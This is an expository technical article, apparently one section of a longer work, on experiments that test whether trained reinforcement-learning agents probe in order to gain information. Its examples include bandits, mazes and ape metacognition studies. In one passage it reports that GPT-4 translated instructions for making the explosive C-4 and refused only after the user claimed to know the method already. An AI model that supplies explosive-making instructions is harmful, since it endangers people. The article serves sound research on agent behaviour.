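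The second agent is a good model of an agent following a memorised route, which keeps taking a step after it has become pointless, although fetching a key is not a probe. Even the first agent picked up an unneeded key about half the time, so an agent that does respond to a condition can show an effect far below 100 percentage points.

Déletang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from 1,000 simulated runs per condition and give no intervals. They recommend adding intervals, because a limited sample can make a failure look rarer than it is.

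An experimenter also needs to check whether the agent remembers what it finds out. In a third experiment, the floor at the start of a corridor indicated which end held the reward, and the agent could see only one tile around itself. Two agents, one with a memory and one without, both chose the correct end in almost every run. The agent without a memory walked along the wall on the correct side, so its position stored the clue. When the experimenters pushed each agent to the opposite wall, the one with a memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. The agent without a memory did so with probability 0.107 after one clue and 0.004 after the other.

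### Changing the use, place and content of the answer

The experimenter can also leave the fact unknown and make it useless. With one pull left, the agent has no later choice to improve. The experimenter can also close the unknown arm after the first pull, or draw a fresh rate for every pull so that one result doesn't help predict the next. In all these cases the agent is as uncertain as before, and pulling the arm still gives up 0.1 in expected reward. A directed agent stops probing, while a Thompson sampler still pulls the unknown arm 40% of the time. The agent must know that the answer is useless, so its training has to include episodes of different lengths or a signal that an arm is about to close.

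Moving the source of the information tests whether the agent has memorised a route. If the two arms swap sides, a directed agent follows the unknown arm to its new place, while an agent with a memorised route keeps going to the old place. In a maze, the experimenter can move the sign that shows where the reward is.

Changing which fact is unknown requires at least two candidates, such as the rates of two unfamiliar arms, B and C. If the display shows B's rate, a directed agent should try C, and if it shows C's rate, the agent should try B. The display gives the same amount of information in both cases, so the change in behavior has to come from which rate the agent still doesn't know.

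Doing well on a task that rewards learning does not show that an agent adjusts in this way. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave agents a new network of five linked variables in each episode, one of them hidden. For four steps, the agent could set one visible variable at a time and watch the others. Then the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent chose another and received its value as reward. Agents that chose their own experiments earned significantly more than agents whose experiments were random.

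This shows that training produced non-random data collection. It does not show that an agent would give up reward for information, because the first four steps offered no reward, only a penalty for answering too early. A fixed routine could also explain the advantage. Dasgupta and colleagues note that setting each variable once is generally enough to work out the network when there is no noise, and the agent has four steps for four visible variables. A random chooser sets all four in only $4!/4^4$, or 9%, of episodes, so an agent that always set them in the same order would do better without keeping track of what it knew. Giving the agent the effects of one variable in advance would distinguish a fixed routine from tracking knowledge, because an agent that tracks its knowledge should use the step it would have spent on that variable for something else.

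Scrambling the outcome of a probe tests whether the agent uses it. With four pulls left, a directed agent tries the unknown arm, pulls it again after a success and returns to the known arm after a failure. If the experimenter secretly replaces the first outcome with a random one, the first pull should not change, because the agent still has the same reason to make it, but the second pull should follow the false outcome. An agent whose later choices do not depend on the outcome is not using the information, however regularly it probes. If training included a warning light that marks scrambled outcomes, a directed agent should also stop probing when the light is on.

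### Decoys that are new but uninformative

Some training methods reward novelty or surprise directly, and the resulting agents may seek out anything unfamiliar. A decoy tests for this. It should look as new as the real source of information and offer the same immediate reward, but reveal nothing that could help later.

In the running example, a suitable decoy is an arm the agent has never pulled, with a display stating that it pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. The outcome of the first pull is as unpredictable as the unknown arm's, since the agent should give success a probability of one half in both cases. Each outcome therefore has an entropy of 1 bit. The difference is in how much the outcome says about the arm's rate $\theta$:

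$$I(\text{outcome};\theta) = H(\text{outcome}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(\text{outcome} \mid \theta)\big]$$

For the unknown arm, this is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. For the decoy, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, because the agent already knows the rate and all the remaining uncertainty comes from chance.

*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) built the same subtraction into a training reward. A simulated robot moves on a plane and has to find a hidden goal. In one circular region, its observations include a random number unrelated to the goal. The exploration reward is the error of a model that predicts what happens next from the robot's experience so far, minus the error of a second model that is also given the task's identity.

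$$r_{\text{int}} = L_{\text{pred}}(\text{experience}) - L_{\text{pred}}^{\text{task}}(\text{task identity})$$

Late in training, the second model's average error in the noisy region was 1.312, but the exploration reward there averaged −0.006. An agent rewarded for prediction error alone would have kept earning reward from the noise. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a screen of static that never becomes predictable. Zhang and colleagues found that the robot stopped exploring the region when the reward included the subtraction.

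Early in training, the same reward was large in any unexplored region, because the model that had the task information learned faster than the one without it. An agent trained only briefly on this reward might therefore fail a decoy test.

An agent that seeks novelty may try the decoy once and never return, whereas an agent that seeks surprise will keep pulling it. The experimenter should therefore record repeat visits as well as the first choice.

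### What each kind of agent should do

The table gives the chance that the agent's next pull goes to the unknown arm or, in the last column, to the decoy. The agent has already pulled the known arm, and 40 pulls remain unless stated otherwise. The agent with a novelty habit always prefers an arm it has never pulled, and the agent with a memorised route always goes to the side where the unknown arm was during training. The softmax agent's randomness comes from an entropy bonus, and its choices depend only on immediate reward.

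| Agent | Rate unknown | Rate shown as 0.5 | Rate unknown, one pull left | Rate unknown, arms swap sides | Decoy replaces unknown arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed exploration | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Novelty habit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 40% | 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Entropy-trained softmax, $\tau = 0.1$ | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
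| Memorised route | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Both the directed agent and the Thompson sampler stop taking the detour when they are shown the rate, but only the directed agent also stops when one pull remains. An agent with a novelty habit and an agent following a memorised route behave differently only when the arms swap sides.

The prediction in the novelty row can depend on how the experimenter reveals the arm's rate. If the agent learns the rate by watching many forced pulls, the arm also becomes familiar, so an agent with a novelty habit will stop pulling it too. Showing the rate as a number on a display leaves the arm untried, so the experimenter can still tell a novelty habit from a search for information.

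Real agents can fall between the rows. An entropy-trained agent with a memory may rate actions by their long-run reward, which includes the value of information. With four pulls left, trying the unknown arm is worth 2.433 and taking the known arm 2.4, as calculated earlier. A softmax over those values with $\tau = 0.1$ picks the unknown arm 58% of the time. If the display shows 0.5, the values become 2.3 and 2.4, and the rate drops to 27%. The 31-point drop is the effect of missing information, and the remaining 27% is noise.

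### Apes, monkeys and the search habit

Animal researchers have used the same design to ask whether apes know when they lack information. *Do apes know that they could be wrong?* (Call, 2010) describes the basic procedure. An experimenter hides food in one of two tubes, and the ape gets the food if it touches the correct tube first. In some trials the ape watches the hiding, and in others a screen blocks its view. Before choosing, the ape can bend down and look inside the tubes. Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children looked more often when they had not seen where the food went. Looking is a probing action, and the two kinds of trial correspond to the two terms of $\Delta$.

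Critics reply that a general search habit would produce the same result. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes this alternative as a simple search strategy, in which an animal goes for food if it sees any and otherwise looks around until it does. The animal needs no awareness of what it knows.

Call gives two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. In 17–34% of trials, depending on the species, apes that had looked only into the empty tube went straight to the other one without checking it. Apes also looked inside the tubes in about 35% of trials in which they had seen the hiding. Call compares this to a traveller checking for a passport that is almost certainly in the bag.

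To test the habit explanation, Call hid the food and then shook each tube so that the baited one rattled. An ape that wants to know where the food is can use the sound and look less, whereas one that searches by habit until it sees food should look just as often. The 16 apes did not look significantly less after hearing the rattle than without it. When the tubes stood at an angle, which made looking harder, the apes that had used sound successfully in an earlier study looked less after the rattle than the apes that had failed to. This experiment's evidence against the habit explanation is therefore limited to a subgroup in one version of the task. In other experiments, apes checked more after a longer delay and when the food was better. Both results are consistent with an animal weighing how likely it is to be wrong and how much it would lose, although better food could also strengthen a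 search habit.

Later studies tested more than searches for food. *Information seeking about tool properties in great apes* reports that apes also looked more when the experimenters had hidden the tools they needed, which is evidence against a habit specific to food. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* tested 120 monkeys on a single decision each, which left them little chance to learn a rule during the test.

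Jordan, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Peek a boo! Information seeking about food and functionality in capuchin monkeys*, varied what the monkeys needed to find out. Sixteen capuchins chose among four cups. In some trials every cup held food and all but one had a lid, so a monkey needed to look from above to find the open cup. In others every cup was open and only one held food, so it needed to look from below. The monkeys looked more when the experimenters covered the cups than when the cups were in view. But the direction in which they looked did not depend on what they needed to find out, and monkeys that looked the right way chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 34% for the rest. The researchers conclude that capuchins can detect that they lack information without knowing what information they lack.

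Jordan and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which four of five capuchins searched every time, whether or not they had seen the food go in. Those monkeys had a lot of training in searching, which may have taught them to search whenever the apparatus appeared.

A trained network could have either problem. It might learn to wander whenever its display is blank, which would produce a large $\Delta$ even though its probes were not aimed at the missing fact. Supplying an answer cannot reveal this by itself, so the experimenter also has to change which answer is missing and check that the probe changes with it.

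### Outcomes that would remove the reason to act

A formal definition of intention uses the same logic as supplying the answer. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed whatever it did, some other action would be just as good for it. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended the payment. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to damage it.

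In simplified form, an agent following policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes is enough. The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it does. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if $Y$ still turned out as it would have under $\pi$. The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects.

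With four pulls left, trying the unknown arm first is worth 2.433. If the agent is certain to find out whether that pull would have succeeded even when it takes the known arm, then taking the known arm is worth 2.533, because the agent collects 0.6 instead of an expected 0.5 and has the same information for the remaining three pulls. A directed agent would therefore switch to the known arm, which shows that it was trying the unknown arm in order to learn. An agent that wrongly expects 0.7 from the unknown arm would still prefer it, so information was not its reason.

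An agent may also have several reasons to make a probe, so removing one may not stop it. Suppose a probe gives up 0.1 in immediate reward and reveals two facts, each worth 0.15 in later reward. If the experimenter tells the agent one fact, the other still makes the probe worthwhile, and the agent continues. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the agent was not seeking information.

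Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version, in which an outcome counts as intended if guaranteeing it changes what the agent does. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game whose coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on normal levels, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end. The behavioral version matches the original definition if the agent chooses optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strictly higher reward. Trained agents rarely meet either condition exactly, so a change in their behavior is weaker evidence of intention.

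Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, measure instead how close an agent comes to the best policy for bringing an event about. From a state $s$, let $P_\pi$ be the agent's probability of reaching the event, and $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. Their measures are

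$$\rho_\pi(s) = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}, \qquad \sigma(s) = P_{\max} - P_{\min}$$

The *intention-quotient* $\rho$ is 1 for an agent that does everything possible to bring about an event. The *scope of agency* $\sigma$ measures how much the agent's choices can affect the event's probability. If the best policy reads a sign in a maze 95% of the time, the worst policy 5%, and the agent 86%, then $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.9. If the sign stands on the only path, every policy reads it, so $\sigma$ is zero and reading the sign is no evidence of purpose.

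A high quotient does not explain why the agent went to the sign. When the evidence is unclear, Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate similar scenarios and average the results. For a car that has hit a pedestrian, these might include a slower car, an earlier view of the pedestrian or a different road surface. For exploration, the most useful variation is one in which the agent already knows the information on the sign. If the quotient stays at 0.9, the agent is going there for some reason other than to get that information.

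Sometimes an experimenter has only one recorded episode and cannot run the agent again. Déletang and colleagues handled this by comparing the episode with reference agents whose motives they knew. They trained one agent to prefer red pills and another to prefer green ones. When an unknown agent took a red pill in one of two rooms, they estimated a probability of 0.992 that it would have taken the red pill in the other room too.

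Such estimates depend heavily on which reference agents the experimenter includes. If a directed agent and an epsilon-greedy agent are the only candidate explanations for a detour and start out equally likely, a single pull of the unknown arm makes the directed agent 95% likely. Adding a third equally likely candidate, an agent with a novelty habit, lowers that to 49%.

### When the supplied answer is itself unfamiliar

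The main objection to all these tests is that supplying an answer may change more than the agent's knowledge. If the agent never saw a rate on a display during training, the number itself may disturb its behavior. Déletang and colleagues show how strongly unfamiliar situations can affect behavior. One of their agents, trained only on rooms with the reward in the southern quarter, collected it 98.6% of the time when it was there, but 71% of the time when it was in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. The agent's goal was the same throughout, so a behavior can decline after an unusual change even if the agent's reason for it remains.

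Ward and colleagues ran into the problem with the language model GPT-4. It translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the behavioral definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it stopped translating once the user already knew how. The researchers suggest that the added sentence may instead have led the model to recognise what the text was, or to give more weight to avoiding harm. With language models, the supplied answer is also text, and its wording can change what the model does, apart from the information it supplies.

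A sham notice directly measures the disturbance caused by the notice itself. It shows an irrelevant number in the same format, such as the rate of an unavailable arm. Suppose the agent probes 90% of the time with no notice, 70% with a sham notice and 10% with a notice giving the unknown arm's rate. The notice itself accounts for 20 points of the drop, and the unknown arm's rate accounts for the other 60. The design with two unfamiliar arms already includes this control, because the display always shows one relevant rate.

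Varying the supplied value shows whether the agent understands the notice. As the displayed rate rises from 0.1 to 0.9, an agent that uses it should switch from the known arm to the unknown one at about 0.6. If the agent takes the known arm at every displayed rate, the notice may have pushed it into a default choice, and its failure to probe at 0.5 means little. The experimenter should run this check for every way of supplying the answer. Nine of the 16 apes in the rattling experiment had earlier failed to find food by sound, so the rattle may not have given them an answer.

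Another control is to make notices familiar by including them in a random share of training episodes. But the agent may then learn a narrow rule to skip the detour whenever a notice appears. To check for this, the experimenter can use notices about the left arm in training and the right arm in the test. An agent that has learned only the narrow rule will probably ignore the new notice or skip the detour even when the notice concerns another arm.

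Researchers can change the number of pulls left without involving the display. If training included episodes of every length from one pull to 40, the agent has often faced an untried arm with a single pull remaining, so nothing about the test is new to it. A directed agent should still stop taking detours when only one pull remains. Researchers can also alter an agent's estimate inside the network, but that may put the network into a state that never occurred in training, so this method needs sham controls too.

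## Varying the training to expose underfitting and leftover noise

Giving a trained agent an answer shows whether its detours depend on what it does not know, but not how training produced them. An experimenter who can retrain the agent or has *checkpoints* (copies of its weights saved during training) can change one part of training at a time and see whether the *detour rate* changes. In the running example, the detour rate is the share of runs in which the agent pulls the unknown arm first.

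The experimenter can vary the strength of the entropy bonus, the length of training or the size of the network. The experimenter can also train a *matched control*, a second agent that learns in the same way on problems where the information is useless. In the two-armed problem, the control's environment could draw a fresh rate for the unknown arm before every pull. Trying that arm would still give up 0.1, but the result would not help predict later pulls.

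| Cause of the detours | Weaker entropy bonus | Longer training | Larger network | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | Rate falls toward zero | No change | No change | Same rate |
| Underfitting | Little change | Falls | Falls | Similar rate |
| Systematic mistake | No change | Falls only if the mistake loses reward | Hard to predict | Often the same rate |
| Thompson-like exploration | Little change | Holds, or gives way to directed exploration | Appears with enough capacity | May persist |
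| Directed exploration | Rises toward 100% | Rises, then holds | Rises, then holds | Near zero |

These predictions assume that each change affects only one thing, which is rarely true.

### Training with several strengths of entropy bonus

If the bonus causes the detours, a weaker bonus should produce fewer of them. The size of the effect can be calculated for the two-armed problem with four pulls left. Under an entropy bonus, the agent's best policy is still a softmax, but the maximum in the earlier recursion becomes

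$$V_n(b) = \tau \log \sum_a \exp\big(Q_n(b,a)/\tau\big)$$

where $Q_n(b,a)$ is the immediate reward of $a$ plus the expected value of $V_{n-1}$ afterwards. This counts both the bonus the agent will collect later and the noise in its own later pulls. The table gives the probability that its first pull goes to the unknown arm.

| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
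| Outcome useful for later pulls | 46% | 42% | 51% | 79% | 100% |
| Outcome useless (matched control) | 45% | 27% | 12% | 0.7% | 0 |

The first agent's rate falls from 46% at $\tau = 0.5$ to 42% at 0.1, then rises below 0.1 because the agent can use what it learns. An experimenter who trained only at 0.5 and 0.1 might therefore mistake its detours for leftover noise. At $\tau = 0.5$, its later pulls are so random that the information is worth only 0.016, compared with 0.133 without a bonus. (The 58% calculated earlier for $\tau = 0.1$ treated the later pulls as free of noise.) A sweep therefore needs several strengths, some close to zero, and ideally a matched control at each.

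Retraining with a different bonus also changes what the agent experiences during training, and so what it learns. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) found that a standard training method reached 9.3% of the maximum reward on Craftax, an open-ended game, without an entropy bonus and 11.7% with one. An agent trained without a bonus may make no detours because it never discovered that probing could help. To avoid this, the experimenter can continue training from one late checkpoint with different bonuses, so that all the agents share the same early experience.

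An entropy bonus may work only within a narrow range of strengths. *Parseval Regularization for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that some entropy bonus helped on simulated robot tasks, while larger values made performance markedly worse. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when a language model was trained for mathematics, its entropy exploded by step 40 with a bonus weight of 0.005 but not with 0.001. An agent trained outside the workable range is a failed run, so its detour rate is little evidence about the original agent.

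It is no longer clear that the bonus matters much for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that researchers have obtained strong results both with and without one. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which entropy falls rapidly when models train on tasks with checkable answers, and adjusts the bonus weight during training. An experimenter who finds detours in a language model should first check whether its training included a bonus.

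The bonus can also produce systematic detours. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a bonus that only spreads out the action probabilities at each state from one that also credits earlier actions for reaching states with high entropy later. Under the second version, the agent gains by going to places where it can act randomly without losing reward. If a room has two buttons with identical effects and $\tau = 0.1$, each step there earns a bonus of $0.1 \ln 2 = 0.07$, so ten steps earn about 0.7, and the agent will give up 0.6 in reward to get there. This detour persists under greedy evaluation and may look like curiosity about the room, but sweeping $\tau$ would show that it depends on the bonus.

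If training included a reward for novelty or surprise, the experimenter should vary that reward as well, because it can cause the noisy-TV problem. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives another example, in which the agent keeps a random display running.

### Reducing the bonus to zero late in training

Many training schedules lower the bonus gradually to zero, a practice called *annealing*. Detours that the bonus caused should then disappear, but how quickly depends on how much reward they lose. Consider a network that outputs one number per arm, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability of the worse arm and $\Delta$ the expected reward it loses over the remaining pulls. Once the bonus is gone, gradient ascent on expected reward changes $q$ at the rate

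$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -2\Delta\, q^2 (1-q)^2$$

where $t$ is the number of updates times the step size. When $q$ is small, it falls roughly as $1/(2\Delta t)$. Getting from 27% to 1% takes a $t$ of about 520 if the detour loses 0.1 and about 5,200 if it loses 0.01. If the detour loses nothing, $q$ never changes.

A detour that remains after annealing is therefore evidence of purpose only if its net loss of reward, after subtracting the value of the information, was large enough for training to remove it. With three pulls left, pulling the unknown arm loses 0.1 in immediate reward but only 0.017 overall, so training removes that detour about six times more slowly than in a matched control. An experimenter who stopped training too early might mistake the remaining detours for directed exploration, although the best policy with three pulls left does not include them.

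In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) give an example where the loss was large. They trained an agent with a memory on problems with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, but the agent did not know which arm paid 5. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payout identified the arm that paid 5. On the first pull, the agent should expect 0.55 from the eleventh arm and 1.4 from any other. The weight of the entropy bonus fell from 1.0 to 0 during training.

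The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm once and then took the arm that paid 5 every time, for an expected total of 20.55. Searching the other arms one by one until it found the 5 would have earned 11 on average. Pulling the eleventh arm first gave up 0.85 of expected reward on that pull, and the agent kept doing it after the bonus was gone, so leftover entropy is a poor explanation. But the eleventh arm was informative in every problem, so the agent could have learned a fixed habit of pulling it first. Telling the agent the winning arm in advance would test whether its first pull depends on needing information.

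Removing the entropy bonus does not remove every incentive to act randomly. Nishimori and colleagues trained agents to maximise the best result from several tries instead of the average result. Suppose arm 1 is the good one with probability 0.75 and arm 0 with probability 0.25, and the good arm pays 1 and the other 0. If the agent makes two independent draws from its policy and keeps the better result, its expected score when it picks arm 1 with probability $p$ is

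$$0.75\,\big(1-(1-p)^2\big) + 0.25\,\big(1-p^2\big)$$

This objective is largest at $p = 0.75$, so the best policy picks the less promising arm a quarter of the time. With a single try, the best policy always picks arm 1. In a simplified version of Breakout, agents trained on this objective without an entropy bonus kept higher entropy during training than agents trained on the standard objective with one. Varying only the entropy bonus would miss this source of randomness.

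### Too little capacity looks like random exploration

Randomness can also remain when the training objective contains no incentive for it at all. Binz and Schulz used no entropy bonus to train the capacity-limited agents described earlier. Their objective was

$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big[q(W)\,\|\,p(W)\big] \le C$$

The network draws its weights $W$ from a distribution $q$ at the start of each problem. A limit $C$ caps the KL divergence, which measures how far $q$ has moved from a fixed starting distribution $p$. Binz and Schulz call this limit the description length and varied it from 1 to 10,000 nats. A low limit keeps $q$ close to $p$, so the agent can learn only a simple strategy.

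The fitted probit weights show how the agents' strategies changed with capacity:

| Description length | What the fitted weights show |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 nats | Noisy choice by estimated reward, with a weight of 0.15 on average |
| 100 to 1,000 nats | Thompson-like randomness grows, and estimated reward keeps a small weight of 0.19 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 nats | Thompson-like randomness keeps growing, and a small uncertainty bonus appears, with a weight of 0.23 |

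With a weight of 0.15, a one-unit lead in estimated reward raises an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to only 56%. The smallest agents' noise reflects what they could not learn, but an observer who saw only one of these agents might conclude that it explores at random.

Neither an entropy sweep nor longer training would have exposed this, because the agents were trained without an entropy bonus and had all converged after a million batches of 32 problems. A capacity comparison can also fail if its range is too small, since agents with 20 and 80 nats would both choose noisily according to estimated reward.

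All the agents had 128 hidden units, whatever their limit on description length. The limit adds noise because the network draws new weights for each problem, whereas a small network with fixed weights might make systematic mistakes. Binz and Schulz explain their low-capacity agents' bad choices on the Iowa Gambling Task as systematic mistakes. The bad options give a larger gain every time, which is easy to learn, and irregular penalties, which are harder to learn. The lowest-capacity agents learned the gains and largely ignored the penalties.

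An earlier experiment by Binz and Endres makes it less likely that the pattern depends on sampling actions. They trained ten agents at each of six capacity settings, and the agents always took the action with the highest estimated value. Under the tightest limits, the agents again chose mainly by estimated reward, and their strategies moved toward that of an unlimited agent as the limits loosened.

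Binz and Schulz also tested agents with capacities of 100 to 10,000 nats on the horizon task, telling each agent whether one or six free choices remained. Agents picked the less familiar machine more often when six remained, and this difference grew with capacity (p < 0.001). They also picked the lower-valued machine slightly more often in long games, but that increase did not vary significantly with capacity (p = 0.89). Experimenters comparing networks of different sizes should therefore measure how the detour rate changes with the horizon, because the overall rate mixes exploration with noise.

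Size has a related effect in language models. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward training improved a 7-billion-parameter model on slot-machine problems, but the same training did not improve a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Agents that learn not to explore

A capable network with a well-chosen bonus can still fail to explore, and an experimenter might mistake its lack of detours for a sign of complete training. Norman and Clune identified how training on total reward can cause this failure, by teaching an agent not to probe while it still can't use the results.

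The trap is more serious when an agent must use what it learns more reliably for exploring to be worthwhile. In the running example with four pulls left, suppose the agent makes the best use of the first outcome with probability $u$ and otherwise picks arms at random. Trying the unknown arm then beats staying with the known arm only if $u$ is above 88%. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed problem, an agent that used what it learned from probing only 6% of the time would do better than one that guessed at random on every pull. This may explain why their agent learned to probe although it also trained on total reward.

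Norman and Clune compared their method, First-Explore, with agents that trained on total reward in three settings. One was the slot-machine family with a sure arm paying 0.5. In another, *Dark Treasure Rooms*, an agent moves blindly around a 9-by-9 grid with eight hidden objects worth between −4 and 2 points each. The grid stays the same for ten episodes. The first visit to an object loses 1 point on average. Only a third of the objects are worth returning to, and those are worth 1 point on average, so a first visit followed by $n$ return visits to a good object has an expected value of

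$$-1 + \frac{n}{3}$$

Exploring is therefore worthwhile only if it leads to more than three return visits. An agent with nine episodes left has to return to good objects more than a third of the time.

In the third setting, *Ray Maze*, the agent observes a maze through 15 distance measurements. The maze has three goal locations, each worth +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and the agent must visit a goal to learn its value. Perfect play over four episodes earns at most 0.64 on average.

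| Average total reward | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported | 5.2 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

VariBAD trains a network to infer which problem it is facing, and HyperX adds a reward for visiting unfamiliar states. Both methods performed poorly even when the sure arm gave no reward, so Norman and Clune left them out of the slot-machine comparison. Thompson sampling earned 123.3 on the slot machines.

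In Ray Maze, the RL² and VariBAD agents learned to spin in place and scored exactly zero in all five training runs. They made no detours, behaved consistently and lost no reward, as a fully trained agent would in a maze with nothing worth finding. A lack of probing is therefore not evidence that training has finished, so the experimenter has to compare the agent's score with what good exploration could achieve, which is 0.64 in this maze.

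Changing how much reward agents lose by exploring is a cleaner test than comparing methods, because First-Explore differed from the others in more than its training objective. When Norman and Clune raised the value of the worst object in the treasure rooms from −4 to 0, so that exploring no longer lost reward at first, RL²'s score rose from 0.2 to 7.2, VariBAD's to 9.6 and HyperX's to 7.5. These methods could learn to explore when training did not initially discourage it.

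Recent work suggests that the trap depends on how the training data are collected. Rentschler and Roberts trained their agents on data from uniformly random actions, so an agent's reluctance to explore could not reduce the variety of its experience. But their problems had no arm with a guaranteed reward, so they did not test Norman and Clune's hardest case. Reward training can still suppress exploration in newer systems. After training, Chen and colleagues' language models earned more on slot machines but permanently abandoned the best arm more often.

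### Following the detour rate over checkpoints

Testing saved checkpoints shows when a behavior appeared. An underfitted agent's detours should decline as training continues. A directed explorer's detours may instead fall and then recover, if Norman and Clune are right about early training. In their account, an untrained agent picks arms almost at random, then learns which arm gives the higher immediate reward and stops trying the other. Its detour rate can recover only after it learns to use the outcomes of its choices. A checkpoint from the low point would look like a greedy agent that had finished learning.

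An agent's score can rise without the agent learning to explore. In the treasure rooms, HyperX's reward rose slowly toward zero throughout training. Norman and Clune explain that the agent was learning to stay still. HyperX gradually reduces its reward for unfamiliar states to zero, and as that reward shrank, the agent stopped walking into traps. Training longer did not help, because the schedule itself produced the rise. Runs a tenth or ten times the usual length gave the same curve, compressed or stretched to fit.

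Exploration can also disappear after it has emerged. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trains language models to mark some of their actions as exploratory, and normally evaluates those actions separately from the ones that carry out the task. Without that separation, training increasingly undervalued the exploratory actions, and both exploration and performance rose and then collapsed. Testing only the final checkpoint would miss the earlier exploration.

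Checkpoints from one training run give evidence only about that run. In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to find out which of two unfamiliar pictures gave a reward and then keep choosing it. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached top performance when the network had two layers of memory, compared with 26% when it had one. Because more than half the runs of the two-layer network still fell short, an experimenter should compare groups of runs before attributing a difference to network size.

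### Training a matched control

A matched control can show whether useful information caused the detours, provided the experimenter measures the detours themselves. Rentschler and Roberts's agents scored less when each problem lasted fewer episodes, but so did Thompson sampling (0 is random play and 1 is perfect knowledge):

| Average episodes per problem | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
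| Trained agent | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.07 |

Thompson sampling ignores how long a problem will last, so its way of exploring did not change. Its score fell because it had less time to use what it learned. The trained agents' lower scores are therefore not evidence that they stopped exploring. To show that they had stopped, the experimenter would have to give the agent and the control the same recorded histories and compare how often each picks the less-known arm.

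A control can also appear to have no effect if the change is too small. When Rentschler and Roberts shortened the agent's memory from 1,024 input tokens (the units in which the network reads its history) to 256, the score did not fall. It was still 0.55 at 64 tokens but dropped to −0.05 at 32. An experimenter who had tried only 256 tokens might have concluded that memory was irrelevant.

As described earlier, agents trained only for the current episode's reward still explored on slot machines, apparently through something like Thompson sampling. So if a control trained this way keeps probing, that doesn't prove the original agent's probes are noise. If the control's detours become rarer as evidence accumulates, they depend on uncertainty, even though training never rewarded their later benefits. In language models, *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) found that training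 for reward across several episodes produced more varied and exploratory play than standard training.

An agent can differ clearly from its control even when its probes are not worthwhile. With three pulls left and an entropy temperature of 0.1, the best policy under the entropy bonus tries the unknown arm 38% of the time, compared with 27% in the matched control. The 11-point difference comes from the value of the information. But an agent that maximised reward alone would never try the unknown arm at that point, because the pull would give up 0.1 in reward for information worth 0.083.

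## Looking for the unknown inside the network

Varying the training can show what produced a detour, but two agents that detour equally often may do so through different computations. If an agent tries the unknown arm to learn its reward rate, its network should hold some record of that uncertainty, and changing the record should change the detour. To test this, the experimenter looks for the uncertainty in the network's activity, checks that the finding is not an artifact, and then alters the activity while keeping the agent's visible situation the same.

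### Training a decoder

A *decoder* is a simple model that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity. The experimenter replays many histories to the agent, records the activity $z$ after each one and calculates how uncertain an ideal reasoner would be at that point. A linear decoder estimates this uncertainty as

$$\hat u = w \cdot z + c$$

The experimenter chooses $w$ and $c$ to minimise the error on some histories and measures the accuracy on others.

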